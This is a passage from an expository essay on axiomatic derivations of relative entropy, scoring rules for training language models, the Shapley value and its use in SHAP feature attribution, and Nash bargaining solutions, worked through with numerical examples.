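For a Bregman divergence, this curvature comes only from H(p), so it cannot depend on q. With a third outcome to absorb the change, we can vary q₁ while keeping q₂ fixed, so the first term cannot depend on q₁. Writing t for p₁/q₁, this means that t φ″(t) is constant. Hence φ(t) is c t log t plus a linear term that cancels from the sum. (The result also holds for two outcomes, but the proof is different.)

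This theorem gives relative entropy good support because each condition is useful on its own and neither refers to logarithms. However, the f-divergence condition requires a sum of a particular form, which data processing alone does not.

*A short characterization of relative entropy* (Leinster, 2017) uses four axioms instead. The divergence must not depend on the order of the outcomes, must be zero when the distributions are equal, and must be a measurable function of the second distribution. The fourth is the chain rule. When an outcome becomes known in two stages, the divergence is that of the first stage plus the average divergence of the second, weighted by the probabilities in p.

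The proof begins with L(α), the divergence between a distribution that gives an event probability 1 and one that gives it probability α. The chain rule gives L(αβ) = L(α) + L(β). Since L is measurable, Cauchy's equation then implies that L(α) = −c log α. Any other divergence can be found by calculating one quantity in two ways, a step that Leinster adapts from John Baez and Tobias Fritz.

In an example with c = 1, p is a fair coin and r lands heads with probability 3/4. Every toss of p also comes with a mark, while r gives marked heads, unmarked heads and marked tails with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If we look at the mark first, it contributes a divergence of L(1/2), which is one bit, and the face adds nothing because heads and tails are equally likely among the marked tosses of both coins. If we look at the face first, the total is the unknown divergence between the coins, plus half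 of L(1/3) for heads and nothing for tails. The two totals must be equal, and half of L(1/3) is 0.792 bits, so the divergence between the coins is 0.208 bits, which matches the formula.

The averaging in the chain rule is the same kind of assumption as Shannon's grouping axiom, and here too, changing the weights produces other formulas. Leinster replaces the weight pᵢ for each first-stage outcome with pᵢ^q rᵢ^(1−q) and obtains the Tsallis version of relative entropy. For q ≠ 1, his proof needs no regularity assumption. Furuichi (2008), in *An axiomatic characterization of a two-parameter extended relative entropy*, changes the rule further and proves uniqueness for a two-parameter family.

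Suppose we drop the chain rule and require only data processing and additivity for independent pairs of distributions. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, proved that the result must be a mixture of Rényi divergences,

R_t(p‖q) = log(Σ pᵢ^t qᵢ^(1−t))/(t − 1),

where t = 1 stands for the limit, relative entropy. For the two coins, the values are 0.100 bits at t = 1/2, 0.208 at t = 1, 0.415 at t = 2 and 1 in the limit of infinite t. The proof uses repeated experiments. Additivity multiplies a divergence by n when one repeats an experiment n times, so the divergence must agree with any ranking of experiments that emerges in large samples. Mu and colleagues showed that, apart from borderline cases, an experiment is more informative in large samples exactly when all its Rényi divergences are higher.

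In *All you need is log*, Balsubramani (2026) considers several distributions at once, as when an auditor compares how a model treats several demographic groups. The two requirements again lead to mixtures, and the logarithm again comes from Cauchy's equation, since data processing rules out the irregular solutions. One kind of building block measures how unlikely samples from all the distributions are to show the same frequencies. For example, if we toss the fair coin and the biased coin equally often, in a long series every ten further tosses of each roughly halve the chance that they give the same number of heads. The complete list of building blocks also includes counterparts of the Rényi divergences above order 1, worst-case ratios of probabilities, and relative entropies between pairs of distributions.

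Balsubramani acknowledges that an earlier paper proved this representation first, for finite sets of outcomes and in a framework that also covers quantum states. His own contribution is mainly the probabilistic meaning of the building blocks and an extension to comparisons with side information. He also describes a result on the cost of information. It assumes that running an experiment with probability λ, and an uninformative one otherwise, costs λ times as much as running the experiment for certain. If additivity and a continuity condition also hold, the cost must be a weighted sum of relative entropies. Relative entropy is therefore canonical for costs that scale with probability in this way, but data processing and additivity alone are not enough to single it out.

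### Training models with cross-entropy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. Developers usually train it to minimize the average log loss on real text. If p is the distribution of the text and q is the model's distribution, this average estimates the cross-entropy

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = H(p) + D(p‖q),

where H is now Shannon entropy. (Leinster notes that cross-entropy satisfies all his axioms except the one requiring zero for equal distributions.) Training cannot change H(p), so minimizing cross-entropy minimizes D(data‖model). For example, if three tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, a model that treats them as equally likely has a cross-entropy of 1.585 bits. Of this, 1.459 bits are the entropy of the data and 0.126 bits are the divergence, the only part that training can remove.

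The Brier score and every other strictly proper score have the same ideal optimum as the log score, q = p. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model and perfect optimization, they would all lead to the same probabilities. The uniqueness of the log score among local rules therefore does not by itself justify cross-entropy training. Parry and colleagues note that estimates from proper scores typically converge to the right answer as data accumulate. These estimates may not use the data as efficiently as possible, though some are less sensitive to bad data.

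The choice does matter if the model cannot represent the true distribution. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and a small model can produce only one of two approximations.

| Model's probabilities | Relative entropy | Brier divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62, 0.379, 0.001 | 0.21 bits | 0.004 |
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.10 bits | 0.035 |

Log loss selects the second approximation because the first gives almost no probability to an outcome that occurs 5% of the time. The Brier score selects the first, which is closer on the common outcomes. A developer who wants the model to cover rare cases has a reason to use log loss, but one who cares mainly about the most likely answers may not.

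The two scores also produce different gradients, the rates of change that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model. Networks usually compute a raw score for each outcome, then exponentiate and rescale these scores to get probabilities. With two outcomes, let q be the probability of the labelled outcome. Raising its raw score reduces the log loss, in natural logarithms, at a rate of 1 − q and the Brier loss at a rate of 4q(1 − q)². At q = 0.5, both rates are 0.5. At q = 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.039, so the model learns about 25 times more slowly with the Brier score when it is confident in the other outcome. This slows the correction of real errors but limits the damage from wrong labels.

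For text, locality also has a computational advantage. Computing the log loss of a sentence requires only the probability of the sentence that occurred, and the loss is the sum of the log losses of its tokens. The Brier score of a sentence would require the probabilities of all possible sentences, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens.

Researchers have nevertheless trained generative models with other proper scores. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies a squared score to language flows, which generate text by gradually transforming random numbers into numerical representations of tokens. It also describes work from 2025 that trained image generators with a version of the energy score estimated from samples, which avoids computing the probability density that the log score would require.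 *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao et al., 2024) made two strictly proper scores, the Brier score and the spherical score, practical for ordinary language models by applying them to one token at a time.

Scoring each token separately has the same ideal optimum as scoring whole sentences, but the loss then ignores the model's probabilities for continuations of any text that did not occur. This gives up the benefit that originally motivated a nonlocal score for sentences. The squared score has weak gradients at low probabilities, which suggests using it for continued training, after log loss has raised the probabilities of most correct tokens, rather than from the start.

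## The Shapley value and its several axiomatizations

Selten's axioms single out the Brier score, while locality singles out the log score. Sometimes, though, different lists of axioms lead to the same formula, which can look like extra evidence that the formula is canonical. The best-known example is the Shapley value, a rule for dividing what a group of people earns together.

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a worth v(S) for every group, or coalition, S of them. The worth is what the members of S can earn without the other players, and it is zero for the empty coalition. Suppose Lena has a left glove, and Ravi and Rosa each have a right glove. A matching pair sells for $1 and a single glove for nothing. A coalition is worth $1 if it includes Lena and at least one of the others, so all three together can earn only $1, and they have to agree on how to divide it.

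### Shapley's axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his solution in 1953. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, gives the axioms in their standard form:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to the worth of all the players together.
- Symmetry: players who contribute the same to every coalition get the same payoff.
- Null player: a player who never contributes anything gets nothing.
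- Additivity: a player's payoff in the sum of two games is the sum of their payoffs in each.

Additivity is the least obvious of these axioms. Hart suggests thinking of averages instead of sums. If a coin flip decides which of two games people will play, the value of taking part is the average of the two games' values.

Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time, in random order, and that each receives the amount by which they raise the worth of the group. The Shapley value is a player's average payment over all the orders. Lena adds $1 unless she arrives first, which happens in two of the six orders, so she gets 2/3. Ravi adds $1 only if the order is Lena, Ravi, Rosa, so he gets 1/6, and so does Rosa. For n players, the formula is

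φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without player i, and s is the size of S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

The uniqueness proof uses unanimity games, in which a coalition is worth a fixed amount if it contains every member of some group T, and otherwise nothing. Players outside T are null players, and the members of T are symmetric, so the first three axioms divide the amount equally among the members. Every game is a sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, and additivity does the rest. The glove game is the game that needs Lena and Ravi, plus the game that needs Lena and Rosa, minus the game that needs all three,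 which corrects for counting the dollar twice. The payoffs to Lena, Ravi and Rosa are therefore

(1/2, 1/2, 0) + (1/2, 0, 1/2) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

Additivity has the same form as Cauchy's functional equation, but this proof needs no regularity assumption because efficiency already fixes the payoffs for every multiple of a unanimity game, including irrational multiples.

The core, which is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving, gives a different answer. If Rosa got 10 cents, Lena and Ravi would have 90 cents between them and could earn $1 without her. The same argument applies to Ravi, so the core gives everything to Lena, as one would expect if Ravi and Rosa undercut each other to sell to her. The Shapley value gives Ravi and Rosa some credit because either of them could have completed the pair.

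The conflict between the Shapley value and the core shrinks in large markets. With two left and four right gloves, the Shapley value of a left glove is about 73 cents, and it approaches $1 as the numbers of gloves grow in the same proportion. Hart describes general results showing that the Shapley values of large market games lie approximately in the core. With three people, though, one still has to decide whether the question is about fair credit or competition.

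### Other derivations of the same formula

Additivity has been the most controversial of the axioms. Young (1982) characterized the Shapley value without it in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, the working paper behind his 1985 article. He kept efficiency and symmetry and added strong monotonicity, which requires that if a player contributes at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, the player's payoff is also at least as large. The proof uses just one consequence of this axiom, that a player's payoff depends only on the player's own contributions.

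To find Ravi's payoff, we can subtract $1 from every group in the glove game that contains both Lena and Rosa. This doesn't change what Ravi contributes to any group, so his payoff stays the same. In the game that remains, Lena and Ravi earn $1 together but nothing if Rosa joins them. Rosa's contributions are the same as in a game where the three lose $1 together and smaller groups earn nothing. In that game everyone gets −1/3 by symmetry and efficiency, so Rosa also gets −1/3 here. The total is zero, so Lena and Ravi share 1/3 equally and Ravi gets 1/6. The same argument gives Rosa 1/6 in the glove game, which leaves 2/3 for Lena.

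Myerson's *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980) started from the idea that two people should gain equally from cooperating. A rule has balanced contributions if, for any two players, each would lose the same amount if the other withdrew. Without Ravi, Lena would share $1 equally with Rosa, and without Lena, Ravi would get nothing. Balanced contributions therefore requires Lena's payoff minus 1/2 to equal Ravi's payoff and, by the same reasoning, Rosa's. Since the three payoffs add up to 1, Lena gets 2/3.

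Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, assign each game a single number P, called the potential. A player's payoff is the amount by which P would fall if that player left, and the payoffs must add up to the group's total worth. Starting from P = 0 for no players, this requirement determines P for groups of every size. Suppose a group is worth 1 if it contains Lena and at least one of Ravi and Rosa, and 0 otherwise. Then P is 0 for any one person and for Ravi and Rosa together, 1/2 for Lena with either of them, and 2/3 for all three. In the full group, Lena's payoff is 2/3 − 0 = 2/3, and Ravi's is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

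Their consistency axiom requires that when a player leaves with their payoff, the rule still pays the remaining players the same amounts. Suppose Rosa leaves. Any coalition of the others can still earn what it would earn with her, minus what the rule would pay her in a game with only her and that coalition. Lena could earn $1 with Rosa and would owe her half, so Lena alone is now worth 1/2. Ravi alone is still worth nothing. Lena and Ravi together are worth 1 − 1/6 = 5/6, which is 1/3 more than they are worth separately. If they split this surplus equally, Lena gets 2/3 and Ravi gets 1/6, as before. The Shapley value is the only rule that is consistent in this sense and splits the surplus equally in every two-player game.

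### How independent are the derivations?

| Derivation | Efficiency | Source of equal treatment | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | axiom | symmetry | null player, additivity |
| Young | axiom | symmetry | payoffs depend only on a player's contributions |
| Myerson | axiom | equal gains for any two players | comparison with smaller groups |
| Potential | part of the equation | one potential for everybody | comparison with smaller groups |
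| Consistency | follows from the other axioms | equal split between two players | a definition of the reduced game |

All five derivations include efficiency and some form of equal treatment. They also overlap in other ways. Young pointed out that his condition is implicit in Shapley's list. If a player makes the same contributions in two games, the player is a null player in the difference between them, so additivity makes the two payoffs equal. Balanced contributions also follows in one line from the potential. Ravi's presence changes Lena's payoff by

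P(all) − P(without Lena) − P(without Ravi) + P(without both),

and exchanging Lena and Ravi leaves this sum unchanged.

We can test this shared dependence by changing the assumption of equal treatment. Myerson also considered unequal weights. Suppose that Lena must always gain twice as much from cooperating as either of the others. She then gets 2/3 in a two-person game, and balanced contributions with these weights gives (5/6, 1/12, 1/12) in the three-person game. Giving Lena a double share in each unanimity game leads to the same result for her, 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/2 = 5/6. If the two derivations had separate reasons for equal treatment, they should not both shift to the same unequal division. In *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, a preprint on an unrelated logarithmic measure of value, Qian (2026) is unusually frank in calling the paper's own two derivations "kin rather than independent".

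The agreement between the derivations is still some evidence that the Shapley value is canonical. A critic who rejects only additivity cannot avoid the value, because the other derivations reach it without that axiom. The critic has to reject efficiency, equal treatment or the way payoffs depend on contributions.

The derivations also differ in how well they hold when the class of games changes. In a voting game, every coalition either wins or loses, and the sum of two such games is usually not a voting game, so additivity constrains the rule little. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* shows that Shapley's axioms do not single out one rule on the class of voting games in which extra votes never turn a win into a loss, but that a variant of one axiom restores uniqueness. Young's theorem holds on several restricted classes of games, according to *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*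 (2008). In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, Neyman (1989) proved that Shapley's axioms determine a game's value even when applied only to that game, its subgames, and their sums and differences. This weakens the complaint that the division of one dollar shouldn't depend on principles for unrelated games.

Games with externalities are harder because a coalition no longer has a single worth. A firm's profit, for example, may depend on whether its competitors merge. If firm 4 disappears, it is unclear what firm 1 should earn against a cartel of firms 2 and 3, because firm 4 might have stayed alone or joined the cartel. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, give these cases weights of 1/3 and 2/3. With these weights, balanced contributions and both consistency axioms they study lead to the same extension of the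 Shapley value. However, the weights come from earlier work, where they were chosen to preserve an interpretation of the potential, so the agreement is partly a result of that choice. *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013) likewise finds that Shapley's and Young's lists of axioms remain equivalent, provided both use the same definition of a contribution.

### Rivals that differ by one axiom

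| Rule | Lena | Ravi | Rosa | Axiom it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | none |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | efficiency |
| Random order, with Ravi always before Rosa | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | symmetry |
| Average of Shapley value and equal division | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | null player |
| Nucleolus | 1 | 0 | 0 | additivity |

The Banzhaf value averages a player's contributions over all coalitions of the other players, counting each coalition equally. Lena contributes to three of the four coalitions, and Ravi only to the one that consists of Lena. The payoffs add up to 5/4, so they can't be a division of $1. But efficiency matters less if the aim is to measure influence, as in voting, where there may be nothing to divide.

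The Banzhaf and Shapley values are both semivalues, which weight a coalition only by its size. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) obtains this family by imposing symmetry on a broader class of weighted averages of contributions. Keeping efficiency but replacing symmetry with a monotonicity condition gives the random-order values, which allow some orders of arrival to be more likely than others. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) credits this theorem to Robert Weber and uses the extra freedom to treat players asymmetrically. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) notes that the Shapley value is the only rule in both families.

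Under a weaker version of Young's axiom, a player's payoff must not fall when neither the player's contributions nor the total worth falls. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) records that, except with two players, the values that satisfy this version, efficiency and symmetry are exactly the mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division. People who want to guarantee everyone a share, even those who contribute nothing, might well prefer such a mixture.

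A coalition's complaint is the amount it could earn on its own minus what its members receive. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. It also requires that each player get at least what they could earn alone. The prenucleolus drops this requirement, but the two coincide in the glove game.

In *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory*, Driessen (1991) reports a theorem by A. I. Sobolev that characterizes the prenucleolus by symmetry, a condition on changes of scale and a consistency axiom. Under this axiom, when Rosa leaves, Lena can now hire her for Rosa's payoff in the whole game whenever this is profitable. At the Shapley payoffs, Lena would pay Rosa 1/6 and keep 5/6. Lena and Ravi together also have 5/6, so Ravi adds nothing and should get nothing, rather than his Shapley payoff of 1/6. No such conflict arises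 if Lena gets everything from the start.

Sobolev also characterized the Shapley value with the same two other axioms, changing only the definition of consistency. Under this definition, a coalition can hire Rosa at that price with a probability that depends on the coalition's size (1/2 for Lena alone). We can't choose between the definitions from the word "consistency" alone, so the disagreement between the two solutions now lies in a definition that may look technical.

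Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler used the nucleolus in 1985 to analyse a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud. With debts of 100, 200 and 300 and an estate of 200, the nucleolus gives the creditors 50, 75 and 75, whereas the Shapley value gives them about 33, 83 and 83. Under the nucleolus, the first two creditors receive 125 together. The first claims only 100 of this, so the second gets the undisputed 25, and they split the rest equally. The same rule divides the combined amount of every other pair. However, Young cites an example by Nimrod Megiddo in which raising the total worth, with nothing else changed, lowers somebody's payoff under the nucleolus, which cannot happen under the Shapley value.

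### Explanations of machine-learning models

One can explain a prediction by treating the model's input features as players and dividing the prediction among them. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized this approach in 2017 under the name SHAP. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains that the attributions are relative to a reference output, usually the average prediction for some background population. The worth of a set of features then depends on what one assumes about the features outside it.

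Suppose a lending model scores applicants 1 if they have a high income and 0 otherwise. It does not use home ownership, but in the data, half of all applicants have a high income, and they are exactly the ones who own homes. For an applicant with a high income and a home, three reasonable games give three different explanations.

| Score used for a set of features | Income | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|
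| Average among applicants who share these features | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average with the other features taken from random applicants | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score with the other features taken from a low-income applicant without a home | 1 | 0 |

Each row is the unique Shapley value of its game. In the first game, home ownership is not a null player because it reveals a person's income. In the second, it is a null player because the model doesn't use it, but calculating the values requires scoring people with high incomes and no home, who never appear in the data. In 2020, Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi drew attention to how the same model can have different Shapley values depending on the game. The same year, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued that fixing these problems requires causal reasoning and that Shapley values don't naturally suit the purposes people want explanations for.

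Recent work has mostly accepted the point about multiplicity. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) argues that the axioms govern only how to combine the worths of coalitions, so they cannot correct a badly chosen game. It concludes that efficiency is the one critical axiom for explanations and that choosing the game is the most important decision. The criticism of the game seems right, but efficiency alone allows many different attributions. If we always add income before home ownership, the first game also gives attributions of 0.5 and 0. This ordering might be sensible if income causes home ownership, but it violates symmetry.

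Other games measure how much the features help predict the true outcome. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) observes that in one such game a feature gets zero importance only if it is independent of both the outcome and all other features. It also objects that the resulting numbers have no tangible meaning, such as a percentage of explained variance. The paper discusses rival axioms that Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman proposed in 2024.

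The main competing method, Integrated Gradients, adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one. It has its own axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) finds that many of the axioms for paths have direct counterparts for games, so the two axiom systems are not independent.

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) also argues against additivity, in its stronger form of linearity. An alternative formula in Driessen's survey shows that the Shapley value depends only on the differences between each coalition's worth and the worth of the players outside it. In the glove game, we can therefore let Lena earn $1 alone, and Ravi and Rosa earn $1 together, without changing anyone's Shapley value. The paper proves that, with three or more players, changes that preserve the Shapley value can alter which order of adding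 players raises the worth fastest. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the values to rank features. But 20 features have more than a million coalitions, and no rule can preserve all their worths in 20 numbers, so a nonlinear rule would also lose information, though not the same information.

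## Rival axioms and rival solutions to the bargaining problem

In the glove game, a dollar counts the same whoever receives it, so the players' earnings can be added. In many bargains, people want different things and cannot transfer satisfaction to one another. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should expect to get from such a bargain. He described the bargain by the set of utility pairs they can achieve together and a disagreement point, the pair they get if they fail to agree.

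Suppose Ida and Tom can work together on one of two projects. One gives each of them a utility of 4, and the other gives Ida 10 and Tom nothing. If they don't agree, both get 0. They can also choose a project by lottery or give up part of a gain, so the achievable utility pairs (u₁, u₂), with Ida's utility first, fill the area with corners (0, 0), (0, 4), (4, 4) and (10, 0). On the edge from (4, 4) to (10, 0), which lies on the line 2u₁ + 3u₂ = 20, neither can gain unless the other loses.

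Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, lists Nash's axioms in their modern form:

- Efficiency: the solution is never a pair that leaves both players worse off than some other achievable pair.
- Symmetry: if exchanging the players leaves the problem unchanged, both get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of a player's utility changes the numbers in the solution accordingly, but not the deal itself.
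- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the solution and the disagreement point remain, the solution stays the same.

Nash built scale invariance into his setup rather than listing it among his conditions, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are unique only up to the choice of zero and unit.

The only rule that satisfies all four axioms is to choose the pair with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. For Ida and Tom, that pair is (5, 3.33), which they can reach by a lottery with a 1/6 chance of the project that favours Ida. Its product is 16.7, compared with 16 at (4, 4).

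To prove this, we measure Ida's utility in units of 5 and Tom's in units of 3.33, so that (5, 3.33) becomes (1, 1). The corners are now (0, 0), (0, 1.2), (0.8, 1.2) and (2, 0), and the two utilities add up to 2 on the sloping edge. Next, we enlarge the set to the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The triangle is symmetric, so by symmetry and efficiency its solution is (1, 1). Returning to the smaller set removes only options other than (1, 1), so by independence the solution is still (1, 1). By scale invariance, it is (5, 3.33) in the original units.

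The argument works for any bargain from which both players could gain, if the set of achievable pairs meets two conditions that Nash assumed. The set must be compact, meaning bounded and including its own edges, so that some pair has the largest product. It must also be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its pairs, so that no other pair ties for the largest product. Lotteries make the set convex. Once the pair with the largest product is rescaled to (1, 1), no achievable pair can add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that pair and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The proof also requires a rich domain, because the axioms must apply to the triangle, a bargain that Ida and Tom don't face.

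Without the symmetry axiom, the remaining axioms also allow rules that maximize a weighted product, u₁ᵃu₂ᵇ with a + b = 1. A weight of 0.6 for Ida gives (6, 2.67). The weights can represent unequal bargaining power, but the axioms don't determine them.

### Three other solutions

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, if the set of achievable pairs grows without changing the most that one player could get, the other player must not lose. These four axioms also lead to a unique solution.

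The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Ida could get at most 10 and Tom at most 4. The largest fraction they can both have is 62.5%, so Ida gets 6.25 and Tom gets 2.5.

Nash's solution violates individual monotonicity. Suppose a third project becomes available, with utilities (7, 3.2). It has the largest product of utilities, so Nash's solution moves there, and Tom's utility falls from 3.33 to 3.2. Tom loses even though Ida's maximum is still 10 and, for any utility she gets, he could get at least as much as before. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both players' utilities rise, to (7.27, 2.91).

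The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates independence. Suppose instead that Ida can no longer get more than 8. The pair (6.25, 2.5) is still achievable, but her maximum has fallen, so the solution moves to (5.71, 2.86). Nash's solution stays at (5, 3.33).

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied solutions that keep the players' gains in a fixed proportion. The egalitarian solution is the case of equal gains, here (4, 4). The utilitarian solution maximizes the sum of the utilities, so it selects (10, 0), which leaves Tom no better off than with no agreement. If several pairs tie for the largest sum, we can choose the most equal one.

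Both of these solutions violate scale invariance. If we double all of Tom's utilities, the egalitarian solution moves from (4, 4) to (5.71, 2.86) in the original units, which hurts Tom, and the utilitarian solution moves from (10, 0) to (4, 4), which helps him. The utilitarian solution also violates individual monotonicity. The project with utilities (7, 3.2) has the largest sum, so adding it reduces Ida's utility from 10 to 7, even though Tom's maximum is still 4.

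| Solution | Rule | Ida, Tom | Scale invariance | Independence | Individual monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | largest product of gains | 5, 3.33 | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | equal fractions of each player's maximum | 6.25, 2.5 | yes | no | yes |
| Egalitarian | largest equal gains | 4, 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Utilitarian | largest sum | 10, 0 | no | yes | no |

All four solutions satisfy symmetry and efficiency as stated above, but the egalitarian solution can waste something that only one player wants. If we halve Tom's utilities instead of doubling them, the egalitarian solution gives each player 2, although Ida could have 4 without reducing Tom's utility.

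The egalitarian solution has the advantage that nobody loses when more becomes achievable. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, by contrast, Tom drops from 2.86 to 2.5 when Ida's maximum rises from 8 back to 10. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the egalitarian idea to games with any number of players and proved that, given some other weak axioms, only egalitarian solutions are monotonic. When players can transfer utility, these solutions are the weighted Shapley values. Monotonicity is a good argument for equal gains, but only for someone who thinks Ida's gains and Tom's can be compared.

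*An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* shows that no solution satisfies all the Kalai–Smorodinsky axioms when there are more than two players. For example, suppose Ida and Tom share one unit of utility in any proportion, and Eva can get one unit however they share it. Each person could get at most 1, so giving everyone the same fraction of their maximum, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does, yields 1/2 each and wastes half of what Eva could have. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai 1983) restored uniqueness by modifying the monotonicity axiom and adding a form of independence that applies only when the players' maximums stay the same. Imai's solution gives Ida and Tom 1/2 each and Eva the full unit. Nash's solution gives the same allocation and extends to three players without such changes to its axioms.

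### For and against independence

Nash defended independence by imagining that two people agree on a fair deal and then promise not to consider certain other deals. They weren't going to choose those deals anyway, so the promise should not change what is fair. More generally, if an arbitrator ranks all possible deals by fairness and picks the fairest one available, removing a lower-ranked deal cannot affect the choice. Someone who rejects independence must therefore say that the fairness of a deal depends on what else was possible.

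Critics can reply that losing unchosen options should affect the bargain. Suppose Ida can no longer get more than 5. Nash's solution is still (5, 3.33), which now gives her the most she can get, while Tom still gets less than his maximum. It seems odd that losing all her better options has no effect on the bargain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes (4.55, 3.64), which gives each of them 91% of their maximum.

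An example from Serrano suggests the opposite conclusion. Two people divide a dollar. One values every cent equally. The other does too, up to 50 cents, but has almost no use for more. Nash's solution is an even split. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the second person only about 33 cents, because the whole dollar would be worth little more to her than half of it. Most people would probably find the even split fairer, since having little use for more than 50 cents is a poor reason for her to get less than that.

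In both cases, one person's utility has a ceiling (or very nearly), and Nash's solution takes that person to it. This seems too generous if the ceiling comes from lost opportunities and reasonable if it comes from modest wants, but the set of utility pairs doesn't show which it is. Nash assumed from the start that his graph of utilities is "a complete representation of the essential features of the situation". The doubts about independence may be doubts about this assumption, which the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also relies on.

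### One concept of a fair bargain or several

Fairness in bargaining still has some content, because the rival solutions are compatible in some cases. If both players value money linearly and can pay each other, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all divide the profit equally, as the Shapley value does for two people. The utilitarian solution allows any division of the profit, including the equal one. The solutions differ when the players have no such common currency.

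Some of the disagreement disappears once we recognize that different situations call for different axioms. Two companies negotiating a contract have no accepted way to compare their satisfaction, so scale invariance is a sensible requirement. A parent dividing time between two children can often tell which of them gains more, so a rule that ignored this difference would be strange.

Nash's description also combines two questions, what bargainers will agree to and what would be fair. He defined a solution as the satisfaction each person "should expect to get", but he also wrote of "fair bargains", and he justified symmetry by equal bargaining skill. Suppose two people divide a dollar. One is cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of the amount, and the other's utility equals the amount. Nash's solution gives the cautious person 33 cents. This is believable as a prediction, because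 someone who is afraid of ending up with nothing will concede more, but it is much harder to defend as a standard of fairness. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the cautious person 38 cents and has a similar problem.

But people can also disagree about what is fair in the same situation. An egalitarian and a utilitarian can agree on all the facts about Ida and Tom, including how their utilities compare, and still recommend different outcomes, (4, 4) and (10, 0) respectively. They disagree about whether a larger total can justify leaving one person with nothing. So there seem to be several concepts of a fair bargain, some of which compete. None of the four formulas is canonical for fair bargains in general.

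### Modelling the bargaining itself

One can try to predict what rational bargainers will do by writing down the rules of a negotiation and working out how they would play. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) started this line of work, now known as the Nash program. Nash hoped the axioms and the model of negotiation would each help justify the other.

In Nash's demand game, both players demand a utility at the same time. They get what they demanded if the demands are compatible, and nothing otherwise. These rules alone do little to determine the outcome. If Ida demands 8 and Tom demands 1.33, neither can do better by changing only their own demand, and the same is true of every other pair on the edge.

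Nash therefore assumed that the players are slightly unsure what is achievable. In the example, suppose the chance that their demands are compatible falls as the total 2u₁ + 3u₂ rises past values near 20. Raising a demand by 1% is worthwhile only if it reduces that chance by less than 1%. When Ida raises her demand by 1%, the total rises by 1% of 2u₁, and when Tom raises his by 1%, it rises by 1% of 3u₂. Both players are content with their demands only if these two effects are equal, so 2u₁ = 3u₂. As the uncertainty disappears, the total approaches 20 and the demands approach (5, 3.33), which is Nash's solution.

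In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a negotiation in which the players take turns making offers and every rejection causes a delay. Suppose each delay reduces the utility of any deal by 10%. Ida begins by proposing (5.26, 3.16). Tom could refuse and propose (4.74, 3.51) in the next round, but the delay would reduce his 3.51 to 3.16, so he has no reason to refuse. Serrano points out that both proposals have the same product of utilities. As the loss from each delay approaches zero, the two proposals move toward each other, and the point with the largest product always lies between them, so both again converge to Nash's solution.

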